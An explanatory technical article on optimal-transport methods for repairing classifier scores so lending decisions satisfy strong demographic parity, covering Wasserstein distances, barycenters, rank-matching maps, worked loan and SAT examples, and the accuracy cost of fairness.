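# Optimal-transport repair of classifier scores: making decisions independent of a sensitive attribute

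## Scores, groups and the distance between distributions

Optimal-transport repair is a family of statistical methods that adjust the scores of a classifier, a computer model that sorts cases into classes, so that the scores no longer depend on a person's race, sex, age or another attribute that should not affect a decision. The methods use optimal transport, the branch of mathematics that studies how to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement. They give every group the same score distribution while changing the scores as little as possible.

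### A score, a threshold and two groups

A bank that lends to individuals might, for example, use a classifier that reads an application (income, debts, length of employment, address) and returns a score $R$ between 0 and 1, here the estimated probability that the applicant will repay. To turn scores into decisions, the bank picks a threshold $\tau$ and lends to everyone whose score exceeds it. This threshold rarely stays fixed. *findr*, a paper on credit scoring (Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook, 2026), lists loan capacity, risk appetite and regulatory requirements among the things that change it.

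The sensitive attribute $A$ records an applicant's group, and $p_a$ is the share of all applicants who belong to group $a$. The cumulative distribution function $F_a(\tau)$ is the fraction of group $a$ with a score of $\tau$ or less, so the bank accepts a fraction $1 - F_a(\tau)$ of that group. The quantile function $Q_a(u)$ does the reverse, taking a fraction $u$ and returning the score at that rank in the group, so $Q_a(0.5)$ is the median.

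Deleting $A$ from the inputs is not enough to make the bank's decisions independent of $A$, because other features stand in for it. Suppose a model sees only the applicant's district, and 80% of group 1 but only 30% of group 0 live in the north of the city. Past loans in the north did better, so the model gives northerners a score of 0.7 and southerners 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the bank accepts 80% of group 1 and 30% of group 0, even though the model has never seen $A$. del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018) make the general point in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* that a classifier can reconstruct the attribute from features correlated with it. In the standard American case, location stands in for race. del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2020) note in *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* that when a decision-maker uses location this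 way on purpose, it is called redlining.

### Parity at one threshold and parity at all of them

Write $\hat Y = 1$ for an accepted application. Demographic parity holds when every group has the same acceptance rate,

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = a) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = b) \quad \text{for all groups } a, b,$$

which is to say that the decision is statistically independent of the attribute. The literature also uses the names statistical parity, group fairness and equal acceptance rate. Whether the accepted applicants go on to repay does not enter the definition, and this separates it from criteria that compare error rates.

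The disparate impact ratio is the acceptance rate of the disadvantaged group divided by that of the favoured group. In the example of the two districts, it is 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 counts as a sign of discrimination. In their review, del Barrio and colleagues trace the rule to a Californian fair-employment commission in 1971. The federal version is in hiring guidelines from 1978. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that these guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of employment law, and the National Law Review reported a plan to rescind their interpretive parts, with final action projected for November 2026.

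Demographic parity concerns decisions, so whether a classifier satisfies it depends on the threshold. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a toy example with four people. Group 0 has scores of 0.35 and 0.55, and group 1 has scores of 0.45 and 0.65. At a threshold of 0.5, a bank accepts one of the two people in each group, so parity holds. At 0.6, it accepts nobody from group 0 but still accepts half of group 1, a gap of 0.5 (the paper prints 0.67, apparently by mistake). A bank that audited its model at 0.5 and later raised the threshold to 0.6 would therefore lose parity even though the model had not changed.

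Comparing average scores, a common shortcut, does not help much. In another example from Han and colleagues, four members of group 0 score 0.4 and the fifth scores 0.9, while everyone in group 1 scores 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, but any threshold between 0.4 and 0.5 accepts a fifth of group 0 and all of group 1. The problem also occurs in larger datasets. When Han and colleagues trained a neural network on US census employment data with a penalty on the gap between men's and women's average scores, the averages were almost equal but the two distributions remained visibly different.

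The remedy is to require that the score $R$ itself be independent of $A$, a stronger condition that Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019) call strong demographic parity in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*. All the functions $F_a$ are then identical, so the groups' acceptance rates, $1 - F_a(\tau)$, are equal at every threshold. Conversely, groups whose acceptance rates are equal at every threshold have the same score distribution. *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023) contrasts this with weak demographic parity, which requires only that the groups' average scores be equal.

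Strong parity is a yes-or-no condition, and almost no real classifier meets it exactly. Repairing scores requires knowing how far apart the groups' score distributions are, and in what units that distance is measured.

### Moving mass at least cost

The scores of group 0 and group 1 are like two heaps of sand, each with a total mass of 1, spread along the line from 0 to 1. The distance between the two distributions can be measured by the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where moving a grain takes more work the further it travels.

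Gaspard Monge's 1781 version of the problem requires a transport map, a rule $T$ that sends each point $x$ to a single destination $T(x)$ so that the moved points follow the target distribution. The optimal map has the lowest average cost. Sometimes no such map exists. Suppose group 0 consists of two people with scores 0.3 and 0.6, and group 1 of three people with scores 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. Each point of group 0 carries a mass of 1/2 and each point of group 1 must receive 1/3, which is impossible because a map cannot split the mass of a point.

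Leonid Kantorovich's 1942 reformulation allows splitting. A transport plan $\gamma$ is a joint distribution that specifies how much mass goes from each $x$ to each $y$, with the two given distributions as its marginals. In the example, the point at 0.3 sends 1/3 to 0.4 and 1/6 to 0.5, and the point at 0.6 sends 1/6 to 0.5 and 1/3 to 0.8. Splitting can be needed with finite samples and with scores that concentrate mass on single values. If the starting distribution has a density, so that no single score carries positive mass, there is an optimal plan that is a map and needs no splitting. *Parametric Fairness with Statistical Guarantees* (2023) and most other papers in this field rely on this standard theorem.

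The Wasserstein distance of order $p$ between the score distributions $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ of two groups comes from the cheapest plan:

$$W_p(\mu_0, \mu_1) = \left( \min_{\gamma} \int |x - y|^p \, d\gamma(x, y) \right)^{1/p}.$$

For $p = 1$ this is the average distance that mass must travel, and for $p = 2$ it is the root mean squared distance. The papers on repair rarely use other orders.

Finding the best plan generally means solving an optimisation problem, but scores lie on a line, so it is enough to sort both groups and match them in order, from lowest to highest. For example, suppose two points at 0.3 and 0.5 must move to 0.4 and 0.8. Matching them in order gives a total distance of 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, while crossing them gives 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. With squared distances, the totals are 0.10 and 0.26. Uncrossing a pair never increases the total, so one can keep uncrossing pairs until everything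 is in order. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) calls this in-order matching increasing rearrangement.

Matching in order means matching people of equal rank, and the quantile functions list the scores by rank. Hence

$$W_1(\mu_0, \mu_1) = \int_0^1 |Q_0(u) - Q_1(u)| \, du, \qquad W_2^2(\mu_0, \mu_1) = \int_0^1 |Q_0(u) - Q_1(u)|^2 \, du.$$

So $W_1$ is the average absolute gap between the two quantile functions, and $W_2$ is the root-mean-square gap. In the four-person example, every rank has a gap of 0.1, so both distances equal 0.1. In the example with equal averages, four fifths of the mass moves 0.1 and one fifth moves 0.4, which gives $W_1 = 0.16$ and $W_2 = 0.2$ even though the difference between the averages is 0. $W_2$ is larger because squaring gives more weight to the longer move.

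$W_1$ has a reading that matters more for lending than the sand does. The area between two quantile functions is also the area between the two cumulative curves, seen from the other axis, so

$$W_1(\mu_0, \mu_1) = \int_0^1 |F_0(\tau) - F_1(\tau)| \, d\tau.$$

The integrand is the gap in acceptance rates at the threshold $\tau$. Jiang and colleagues showed that $W_1$ is therefore the average gap in acceptance rates when the threshold is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the example of the four people, the rates differ by 0.5 for thresholds from 0.35 to 0.45 and from 0.55 to 0.65, which together cover a fifth of the range, so the distance is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If the outputs are yes-or-no decisions, the distance equals the familiar gap in acceptance rates, because a mass equal to that gap has to move from 0 to 1. *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance* (2024)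 proves this equivalence.

### Two groups that do not overlap

There are older ways to compare distributions. Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event,

$$d_{TV}(\mu_0, \mu_1) = \sup_B |\mu_0(B) - \mu_1(B)|,$$

where $B$ ranges over all sets of scores. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance allows only events of the form "the score is at most $\tau$":

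$$d_{KS}(\mu_0, \mu_1) = \sup_\tau |F_0(\tau) - F_1(\tau)|.$$

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap in acceptance rates at any threshold, while $W_1$ is the average gap. These distances are 0 exactly when strong demographic parity holds, but they can differ when it doesn't.

Suppose the scores of group 0 are uniformly distributed between 0.40 and 0.42, and those of group 1 have the same distribution, shifted upwards.

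| Shift of group 1 | Total variation | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | $W_1$ and $W_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.03 | 1 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Total variation stays at its maximum of 1 as long as the intervals do not overlap, however close the groups are. It starts to fall only once the shift drops below 0.02. The Wasserstein distance shrinks in proportion to the shift throughout.

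It would be wrong to conclude that total variation has missed the point. A shift of 0.03 still lets anyone who sees a score name the group with certainty. In the 2018 paper del Barrio and colleagues made this exact: if someone guesses the attribute as well as the data permit, the average of the error rates in the two groups is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - d_{TV}\right),$$

which is 0 when total variation is 1, and 1/2, a coin toss, when it is 0. The lender has reason to care too. With a shift of 0.03, a threshold of 0.425 accepts all of group 1 and nobody from group 0, while $W_1$ reports an average gap of three percentage points. Both numbers are right. The groups come completely apart, but only for thresholds in a thin band, and an average over all thresholds dilutes that band. Real thresholds tend to sit where they separate applicants, so a small $W_1$ is weaker comfort than it looks. Medina-Olivares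 and colleagues, who train with this distance, say as much: lowering it does not secure the chosen fairness criterion at each later threshold.

The literature on repair relies heavily on Wasserstein distances, partly because repair moves scores and these distances measure how far they move. The other reason is practical. Researchers have only samples, not the true distributions, and two samples of scores with many decimal places will typically have no value in common. Their total variation distance is then 1 even if both came from the same distribution, whereas the Wasserstein distance between them is small and easy to compute. Jiang and colleagues give this as their reason for choosing it. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance also works with samples, and auditors do use it, but it measures only the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, not how far anyone's score would have to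 move.

### A distribution in the middle

Repair needs a destination. If the aim is to disturb the scores as little as possible, the natural candidate is the Wasserstein barycenter, the distribution with the smallest weighted total transport cost to the groups:

$$\nu^* = \arg\min_{\nu} \sum_a p_a W_2^2(\mu_a, \nu).$$

On a line it has an explicit form. The cost is an integral over ranks, so one can minimise it rank by rank, and the number with the smallest weighted sum of squared gaps to the values $Q_a(u)$ is their weighted mean. The barycenter's quantile function is therefore

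$$Q^*(u) = \sum_a p_a Q_a(u).$$

The barycenter is quite different from the pooled distribution of all the scores. For the narrow groups in the table, with a shift of 0.20 and equal shares, the pooled distribution has two humps, at 0.41 and 0.61, while the barycenter has one, from 0.50 to 0.52, as narrow as the originals. If group 0 makes up three quarters of the applicants, the barycenter's hump runs from 0.45 to 0.47, closer to that group's scores. Repair moves each group's scores to the barycenter while keeping each applicant's rank within their group.

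Some authors, including Jiang and colleagues, minimise the weighted sum of $W_1$ distances instead. The best value at each rank is then a weighted median rather than a mean. With two groups of unequal size, the weighted median is the larger group's value, so only the smaller group's scores move. If the groups are the same size, any value between the two quantiles does equally well, so the barycenter is no longer unique.

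### Where to intervene

Engineers can apply these tools at three stages. Pre-processing changes the training data so that the features no longer reveal the attribute. In-processing changes how the model is trained, for instance by adding a penalty on the distance between the groups' score distributions to its objective. Post-processing adjusts the trained model's scores without changing the model, usually with a different rule for each group, which is illegal in some places.

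## How scores are moved to a common distribution

To repair an applicant's score after training, a bank needs the score $r$, the applicant's group $a$ and the distribution of scores in every group. It finds the applicant's rank within their own group, $u = F_a(r)$, and then replaces $r$ with the score that has rank $u$ in the common distribution.

If the common distribution is the barycenter, with quantile function $Q^*$, the rule is

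$$g(r, a) = Q^*(F_a(r)) = \sum_b p_b \, Q_b(F_a(r)).$$

Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, derived this formula for models that predict a quantity, such as a salary, and their reading of it for two groups is the easiest to follow. The applicant's own group contributes the term $p_a r$, because looking up a person's rank in their own group returns their own score. The other group contributes the score $t$ of a counterpart, the person who holds the same rank there. So

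$$g(r, a) = p_a \, r + (1 - p_a) \, t.$$

Two job candidates at the 70th percentile of their respective groups get the same repaired salary, which lies between their two market salaries and closer to that of the candidate from the larger group. If group $a$ makes up a fraction $p_a$ of the population, its candidate's salary moves a fraction $1 - p_a$ of the distance to the other candidate's, so salaries change more in the smaller group.

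Jiang and colleagues implement the rule by dividing each group into 100 equal-sized bins, ordered by score, and giving everyone in a bin the highest score in the matching bin of the target distribution.

When the scores in each group follow a normal distribution, with mean $m_a$ and standard deviation $s_a$, the map is a straight line:

$$g(r, a) = m^* + s^* \, \frac{r - m_a}{s_a}, \qquad m^* = \sum_b p_b m_b, \quad s^* = \sum_b p_b s_b.$$

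*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), which applied rank matching to the features of a dataset before others applied it to scores, illustrates this with invented results for the SAT, the American college admission test. Women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The common distribution has a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A man with 500 points is two standard deviations above the men's average, so his score moves up to 625, which is two above the common mean. A woman with 750 points is also two standard deviations above the women's average, so her score moves down to 625.

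### Why the group drops out

Knowing a person's rank within their own group does not help identify the group, because a tenth of every group is in that group's bottom tenth. The proof of independence makes this precise.

Suppose that $F_a$ is continuous, so that no single score carries positive mass. Take any $u$ between 0 and 1, and let $t$ be the largest score with $F_a(t) = u$, which exists because $F_a$ is continuous. A member of group $a$ has a rank of at most $u$ exactly when their score is at most $t$. Hence

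$$P(F_a(R) \le u \mid \text{group } a) = P(R \le t \mid \text{group } a) = F_a(t) = u.$$

In every group, the rank $F_a(R)$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The repaired score is obtained by applying the same function, $Q^*$, to this rank, so the repaired scores have the same distribution in every group, which is strong demographic parity. This common distribution is the barycenter, because $Q^*$ is the barycenter's quantile function and applying a quantile function to a uniform variable produces the corresponding distribution.

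The proof uses continuity, so it fails where many applicants share a score, as in the example of the two districts, unless ties are broken at random. It does not use the averaging in $Q^*$. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that every rule of the form $Q(F_a(r))$ satisfies parity, whatever quantile function $Q$ is used. Because the ranking $F_a(r)$ ensures parity, the fairness constraint disappears from the problem, and the only thing left to choose is $Q$, which determines how far people's scores move.

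For a given target, matching ranks also changes the scores least overall, as *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) proves for starting distributions with a density. Applying two of these optimal maps in succession gives another optimal map, a property that *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) identifies as special to one dimension. A bank that later prefers a different target can therefore repair the already repaired scores, and, except where there are ties, everyone gets the same score as they would from a direct repair.

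*Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) also uses transport for criteria other than demographic parity. Its method aligns the groups' error rates, such as the share of good borrowers whom the bank turns down, at all thresholds at once.

### A hundred applicants

Suppose 100 people apply for a loan, 60 from group A and 40 from group B. Each group has five different scores, all equally common, so each row of the table represents 12 people in group A and 8 in group B.

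| Rank within the group | Score in group A | Score in group B | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| Second fifth | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| Middle fifth | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| Highest fifth | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.82 |

Each repaired score is 0.6 times the score in group A plus 0.4 times the score in group B. In the middle row, it is $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$. Although the scores are not continuous, the repaired distributions are identical because the two groups have the same number of equally frequent values, so their ranks match.

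If the bank lends to everyone with a score above 0.5, it accepts 60% of group A and 20% of group B before the repair, and 60% of both groups afterwards. At this threshold, nobody in group A loses a loan, and the 16 people in the third and fourth fifths of group B gain one.

The bank makes 60 loans instead of 44, which it may not be able to afford. Raising the threshold to 0.55 cuts the number to 40 and keeps the rates equal, but the middle fifth of group A now loses its loans. The repair equalises the rates at each threshold but does not hold the total number of loans constant, so a bank with a fixed budget has to choose a new threshold.

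The average score of the 100 applicants stays at 0.524. In the middle row, 12 people lose 0.08 each and 8 people gain 0.12 each, so the total lost and the total gained are both 0.96. The same cancellation happens at every rank, because the repaired value is the average of the two groups' scores weighted by the groups' shares. Chzhen and colleagues compare the salaries of one candidate from each group and find that fairness changes their combined pay by $(p_2 - p_1)$ times the difference between their salaries, where group 2 is the larger one. But an employer whose candidates come in the proportions $p_1$ and $p_2$ would pay nothing extra overall.

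Within each group, the order of the applicants is the same as before. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* uses the term strong rank preservation for a repair that leaves everyone at their old rank in their own group, and argues that it lets a decision-maker keep choosing stronger applicants over weaker ones. Preserving the order also costs nothing, according to a result in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*. Take any rule, collect the values that it gives to a group and hand them out again in the order of the original scores. The group's distribution does not change, and the expected loss does not rise as long as the loss function favours giving higher values to people with higher scores. Formally, if $C(z, q)$ is the expected loss from giving the value $q$ to a person whose original score is $z$, the condition is

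$$\frac{\partial^2 C}{\partial z \, \partial q} < 0.$$

For squared error this derivative is $-2$. For log loss, the usual training objective of a classifier that outputs probabilities, it is $-1/(q(1-q))$, which is also negative everywhere.

The repair can change the order of people from different groups. Twelve people in group A and eight in group B start with a score of 0.5. This score is low for group A and high for group B, so the repair moves the twelve down to 0.38 and the eight up to 0.68. Anyone who believes that the original scores measure the same thing in both groups will object. But whatever the target distribution, a repair that keeps the order within each group and gives both groups the same distribution will generally give different scores to people who started with equal scores but different ranks within their groups.

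### Which decisions change

Applicants care more about decisions than about scores, so it matters how many decisions a repair reverses. When the decision threshold is drawn uniformly, the distance $W_1$ equals the average gap in acceptance rates. Jiang and colleagues proved that it also equals the expected share of group 0 whose decisions change when optimal transport moves their scores onto the distribution of group 1.

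All three quantities equal the area of the same region. The region lies in a square with ranks $u$ on the horizontal axis and thresholds $\tau$ on the vertical axis, and it consists of the points $(u, \tau)$ where $\tau$ is between $Q_0(u)$ and $Q_1(u)$. Its height at $u$ is $|Q_0(u) - Q_1(u)|$, so integrating over $u$ gives an area of $W_1(\mu_0, \mu_1)$.

We can also measure the same region row by row. The score at rank $u$ in group $a$ is at most $\tau$ exactly when $u \le F_a(\tau)$, so the shaded ranks in the row at height $\tau$ lie between $F_0(\tau)$ and $F_1(\tau)$. The width of the shaded part is $|F_0(\tau) - F_1(\tau)|$, which is the gap in acceptance rates at that threshold. Adding up the rows gives the average gap. Transport moves the person at rank $u$ from $Q_0(u)$ to $Q_1(u)$. The decision about that person changes exactly when the threshold $\tau$ lies between these two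 scores, which is when $(u, \tau)$ is in the shaded region.

The original proof is longer. It uses a 1905 formula for integrating inverse functions and assumes that the cumulative distribution functions are differentiable and invertible. Measuring the region in both directions requires neither assumption.

In the example, the gaps between the groups at the five ranks are 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, so $W_1 = 1.2/5 = 0.24$. The acceptance rates give the same number:

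| Threshold | Accepted from group A | Accepted from group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 100% | 80% | 20 points |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 100% | 60% | 40 points |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 40% | 0% | 40 points |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 20% | 0% | 20 points |

There is no gap below 0.1 or above 0.9. Each row covers a tenth of the range and the gaps add up to 240 points, so the average gap is 24 points, or 0.24.

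The rows of the square also show that the share of changed decisions equals the gap in acceptance rates at every threshold, not only on average as in the proposition. For example, at a threshold of 0.55, moving group A onto the distribution of group B changes the scores 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.4 and 0.5. Two fifths of the group lose their loans, which matches the 40-point gap. No rule could close this gap by changing fewer of group A's decisions, because lowering its acceptance rate from 60% to 20% means turning down at least 40% of the group. Matching ranks reaches this minimum at every threshold, since all the changes within a group at a given threshold go in the same direction. A rule that produced the same distribution but changed people's order would reverse some decisions without improving parity.

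This leads to the argument of Jiang and colleagues for a particular target. If every group moves to a common distribution $\nu$, the expected share of all decisions that change is

$$\sum_a p_a W_1(\mu_a, \nu),$$

because group $a$ contributes a fraction $p_a$ of the applicants. The distribution that minimises this sum is, by definition, the $W_1$ barycenter, with the shares of the groups as weights. So the least disruptive way to make decisions independent of the group is to match ranks with the $W_1$ barycenter.

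The best target does not depend on the assumption that the bank draws its threshold uniformly at random, which no bank does. With two groups of different sizes, the bank has to pick a common acceptance rate between the two existing rates at any given threshold. Moving this rate away from the larger group's rate changes decisions for a fraction of that group and avoids changing them for the same fraction of the smaller group, so the total number of changed decisions rises. The best common rate is therefore the larger group's existing rate at every threshold. With more groups, it is a weighted median of the existing rates. *Wasserstein medians* (Carlier, Chenchene and Eichinger, 2023) proves that a distribution on a line is a $W_1$ barycenter exactly when its cumulative distribution function is a weighted median of the groups' functions at every point. The $W_1$ barycenter thus minimises the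 number of changed decisions wherever the bank puts its threshold.

### The choice of target

The $W_1$ barycenter of groups A and B is the distribution of group A, which has 60% of the applicants. The next table compares it with the $W_2$ barycenter and the pooled distribution of all 100 scores. Jiang and colleagues also tried the pooled distribution as a target because it requires no barycenter.

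| Common distribution | Accepted above 0.5, both groups | Average movement | Average squared movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| $W_2$ barycenter | 60% | 0.1152 | 0.0144 |
| $W_1$ barycenter (group A's own) | 60% | 0.0960 | 0.0240 |
| Pooled distribution | 44% | 0.1152 | 0.0192 |

Each barycenter is better by the measure that defines it. When the threshold is random, the average movement equals the expected share of changed decisions, so the $W_1$ barycenter changes 9.6 of the 100 decisions on average and the $W_2$ barycenter about 11.5. At a threshold of 0.5, both change the same 16 decisions, but at 0.55 the $W_1$ barycenter changes 16 and the $W_2$ barycenter changes 20.

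The two barycenters differ less in total movement than in whose scores move. With the $W_2$ barycenter, members of group A lose 0.096 on average and members of group B gain 0.144. With the $W_1$ barycenter, group A keeps its scores and members of group B gain 0.24 on average. Which group moves under $W_1$ depends only on which is larger. If group B had 60% of the applicants, its scores would stay the same and members of group A would lose 0.24 on average.

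When a group's share passes one half, the $W_1$ barycenter jumps from the other group's distribution to that group's own, even if the pool of applicants has barely changed. The $W_2$ barycenter moves gradually with the shares. Carlier and colleagues study the $W_1$ version because it is robust. In their general setting, corrupting any part of the data with less than half of the weight cannot move the barycenter arbitrarily far. In a repair, this robustness means that a minority's scores have no influence on the target.

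When the two groups are equally large, the $W_1$ barycenter is not unique. The $W_2$ barycenter is one solution, and so is any mixture of the two distributions, as Carlier and colleagues show, including the pooled distribution and each original. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* has this problem with two groups of any size, because its target is a median that counts each group once. That median can lie anywhere between the two groups, and the SAT example uses the midpoint without explanation. By contrast, the $W_2$ barycenter of distributions on a line is always unique, as *Estimating the Wasserstein barycenter of one-dimensional distributions under sparse sampling* (2026) notes.

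These ties matter because distributions that are equally good by the $W_1$ criterion can have very different effects on individuals. Consider again the two equally sized groups with scores from 0.40 to 0.42 and from 0.60 to 0.62. Matching ranks with their pooled distribution moves one member of the lower group from 0.409 to 0.418 and another from 0.411 to 0.602, which widens the gap between them from 0.002 to 0.184. The $W_2$ barycenter moves the same two people to 0.509 and 0.511.

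One practical advantage of the pooled distribution is that it preserves the overall acceptance rate at every threshold. In the example, the bank could keep its threshold of 0.5 and still make 44 loans per 100 applicants, now at equal rates across groups. Whether that justifies moving people with nearly equal scores far apart depends on how much the groups' scores differ before the repair.

In *A General Approach to Fairness with Optimal Transport*, Chiappa, Jiang and colleagues (2020) recommend the $W_2$ barycenter for regression, where the aim is a small squared deviation from the original prediction, and the $W_1$ barycenter for classification, where the aim is to change few decisions. This is sensible if a classifier's score is used only to make a yes-or-no decision. But many lenders also use the score as a probability, for instance to set an interest rate, which strengthens the case for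 the $W_2$ barycenter.

Suppose that the original scores are correct, so that 60% of the people in group A with a score of 0.6 repay, as do 40% of those in group B with a score of 0.4. The middle row of the first table has 12 such people from group A and 8 from group B. Of these 20, we expect $7.2 + 3.2 = 10.4$ to repay, or 52%, which matches the repaired score of 0.52. This score is correct for the 20 people together but not for either group alone, which is why accuracy falls. The $W_1$ barycenter would give all 20 a score of 0.6. Its average score over all applicants is 0.62, but only 52.4% will repay, so a bank that priced its loans by these scores would lose money.

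Feng and colleagues arrive at the same target from the loss function. They choose the value $q$ at each rank to minimise the expected loss over everyone who holds that rank. For squared error, the answer is the weighted mean of the groups' scores. For log loss, the quantity to minimise at rank $u$ is

$$-Q^*(u) \log q - (1 - Q^*(u)) \log(1 - q).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $q = Q^*(u)$, so the $W_2$ barycenter is also the best common distribution for a classifier trained with log loss.

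Minimizing absolute error does not lead to the $W_1$ barycenter in the same way. In the regression model, where the outcome is the prediction plus random noise, the best value at each rank is a median of the outcomes, including the noise, and usually has no closed formula. The $W_1$ barycenter instead keeps the new decisions close to the old ones, even if the old ones were inaccurate.

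## What the repair costs in accuracy

In the loan example, the repair gives the same score to a person with a 60% chance of repaying and a person with a 40% chance. If the groups' best predictions have different distributions, every predictor that is independent of the group must make such errors. For squared error, a theorem gives their minimum size.

Let $Y$ be the outcome, which is 1 if an applicant repays and 0 if not, and let $X$ be the applicant's features. The best prediction is $\eta = E[Y \mid X, A]$, which has the lowest mean squared error of any function of the features and the attribute. In group $a$, its distribution is $\mu_a$. If the output of a predictor $g$ is independent of $A$, its mean squared error exceeds that of $\eta$ by at least

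$$\min_{\nu} \sum_a p_a W_2^2(\mu_a, \nu).$$

This is the transport cost of moving every group to the $W_2$ barycenter. If each $\mu_a$ has a density, the repair of $\eta$ reaches the bound, so no other way of training or adjusting a model can satisfy strong demographic parity with a lower squared error. Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet, in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, and Chzhen and colleagues found the theorem independently in 2020. Later papers, such as *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026), also use this transport cost to measure a predictor's unfairness, and by that measure the least extra error equals the unfairness of the best prediction.

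### Both directions of the proof

The first step removes the outcomes from the problem. For any predictor $g$,

$$E(Y - g)^2 = E(Y - \eta)^2 + E(\eta - g)^2.$$

The cross term from expanding the square, $2E[(Y - \eta)(\eta - g)]$, is zero because, among people with the same features and attribute, $\eta - g$ is constant and $Y - \eta$ averages to zero. The extra error of $g$ is therefore its mean squared distance from the best prediction, $\eta$.

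For the lower bound, take any $g$ that is independent of $A$, and let $\nu$ be the distribution of its output, which is the same in every group. Each member of group $a$ has a pair of numbers, $\eta$ and $g$. The joint distribution of these pairs has the marginals $\mu_a$ and $\nu$, so it is a transport plan from $\mu_a$ to $\nu$, and it cannot cost less than the cheapest plan:

$$E[(\eta - g)^2 \mid A = a] \ge W_2^2(\mu_a, \nu).$$

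Weighting each group's extra error by $p_a$ and summing gives a total of at least $\sum_a p_a W_2^2(\mu_a, \nu)$. The barycenter is the $\nu$ that minimises this sum, which proves the bound.

The other direction requires a predictor that attains the lower bound. Let $\nu^*$ be the barycenter. Since $\mu_a$ has a density, the optimal transport plan from $\mu_a$ to $\nu^*$ is a map, the rank-matching rule $T_a = Q^* \circ F_a$. The predictor $T_a(\eta)$ has distribution $\nu^*$ in every group, so it is independent of $A$. Its mean squared distance from $\eta$ within group $a$ is $W_2^2(\mu_a, \nu^*)$, and the weighted sum over groups equals the lower bound.

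Only the second direction uses the assumption that densities exist, and a weaker assumption is enough. In *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, Divol and Gaucher (2024) assume only that no single prediction has positive mass.

The two-district example shows what happens when this fails. Suppose the two groups are equally large, the district is the only feature, and 70% of northerners and 40% of southerners repay, whichever group they belong to. A rule without randomness gives all northerners in a group the same score, and likewise all southerners. Group 1 is 80% northerners and 20% southerners, while group 0 is 30% northerners and 70% southerners, so the two score distributions can match only if everyone gets the same score. The best such score is the overall repayment rate of 0.565, which adds 0.0223 to the squared error.

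The theorem's lower bound is 0.0113, about half of that, and a randomised repair achieves it. A lottery picks five in seven southerners of group 0 to move up to 0.55 and five in eight northerners of group 1 to move down to 0.55. Everyone else keeps their score. Le Gouic and colleagues describe this randomised repair for the general case. It is more accurate, but two neighbours from the same group with identical applications can get different scores.

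### The size of the cost

With two groups, the barycenter cost has a simple form. Let $d$ be the gap between the groups' scores at some rank. The repair moves the member of group 1 at this rank by $p_2 d$ and the member of group 2 by $p_1 d$. The weighted sum of the squares is

$$p_1 (p_2 d)^2 + p_2 (p_1 d)^2 = p_1 p_2 d^2,$$

and averaging over all ranks gives a total cost of $p_1 p_2 W_2^2(\mu_1, \mu_2)$.

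In the example with 100 applicants, the mean squared gap between the groups' scores is 0.06, so the mean squared change in scores from the repair is $0.6 \times 0.4 \times 0.06 = 0.0144$. If the original scores $r$ are the true repayment probabilities, their squared error is the average of $r(1 - r)$, which is 0.19, and the repair raises it by 7.6% to 0.2044. Giving everyone the average score of 0.524 would also satisfy parity but would add 0.0594 to the squared error.

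The repair raises squared error more in group B (by 0.0216 per person) than in group A (by 0.0096), because it moves the smaller group's scores further. The overall increase can be small even when the increase for a minority is large. If group B made up only 10% of the applicants, for example, the overall increase would fall to 0.0054, but the increase per member of group B would rise to 0.0486.

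For normal distributions the cost depends only on means and standard deviations. The quantile function of group $a$ is $m_a + s_a z(u)$, where $z$ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. The gap at rank $u$ is $(m_1 - m_2) + (s_1 - s_2) z(u)$. Since $z$ has mean 0 and mean square 1, squaring and averaging gives

$$W_2^2(\mu_1, \mu_2) = (m_1 - m_2)^2 + (s_1 - s_2)^2.$$

Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025) show in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* that, with two or more groups, the barycenter cost is the variance of the group means plus the variance of the group standard deviations. In the invented SAT example, with as many women as men, the variance of the means is $150^2/4 = 5625$ and the variance of the standard deviations is $50^2/4 = 625$. The root-mean-square change in a score is therefore $\sqrt{6250}$, or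 about 79 points, and nine tenths of the squared change comes from the difference in means.

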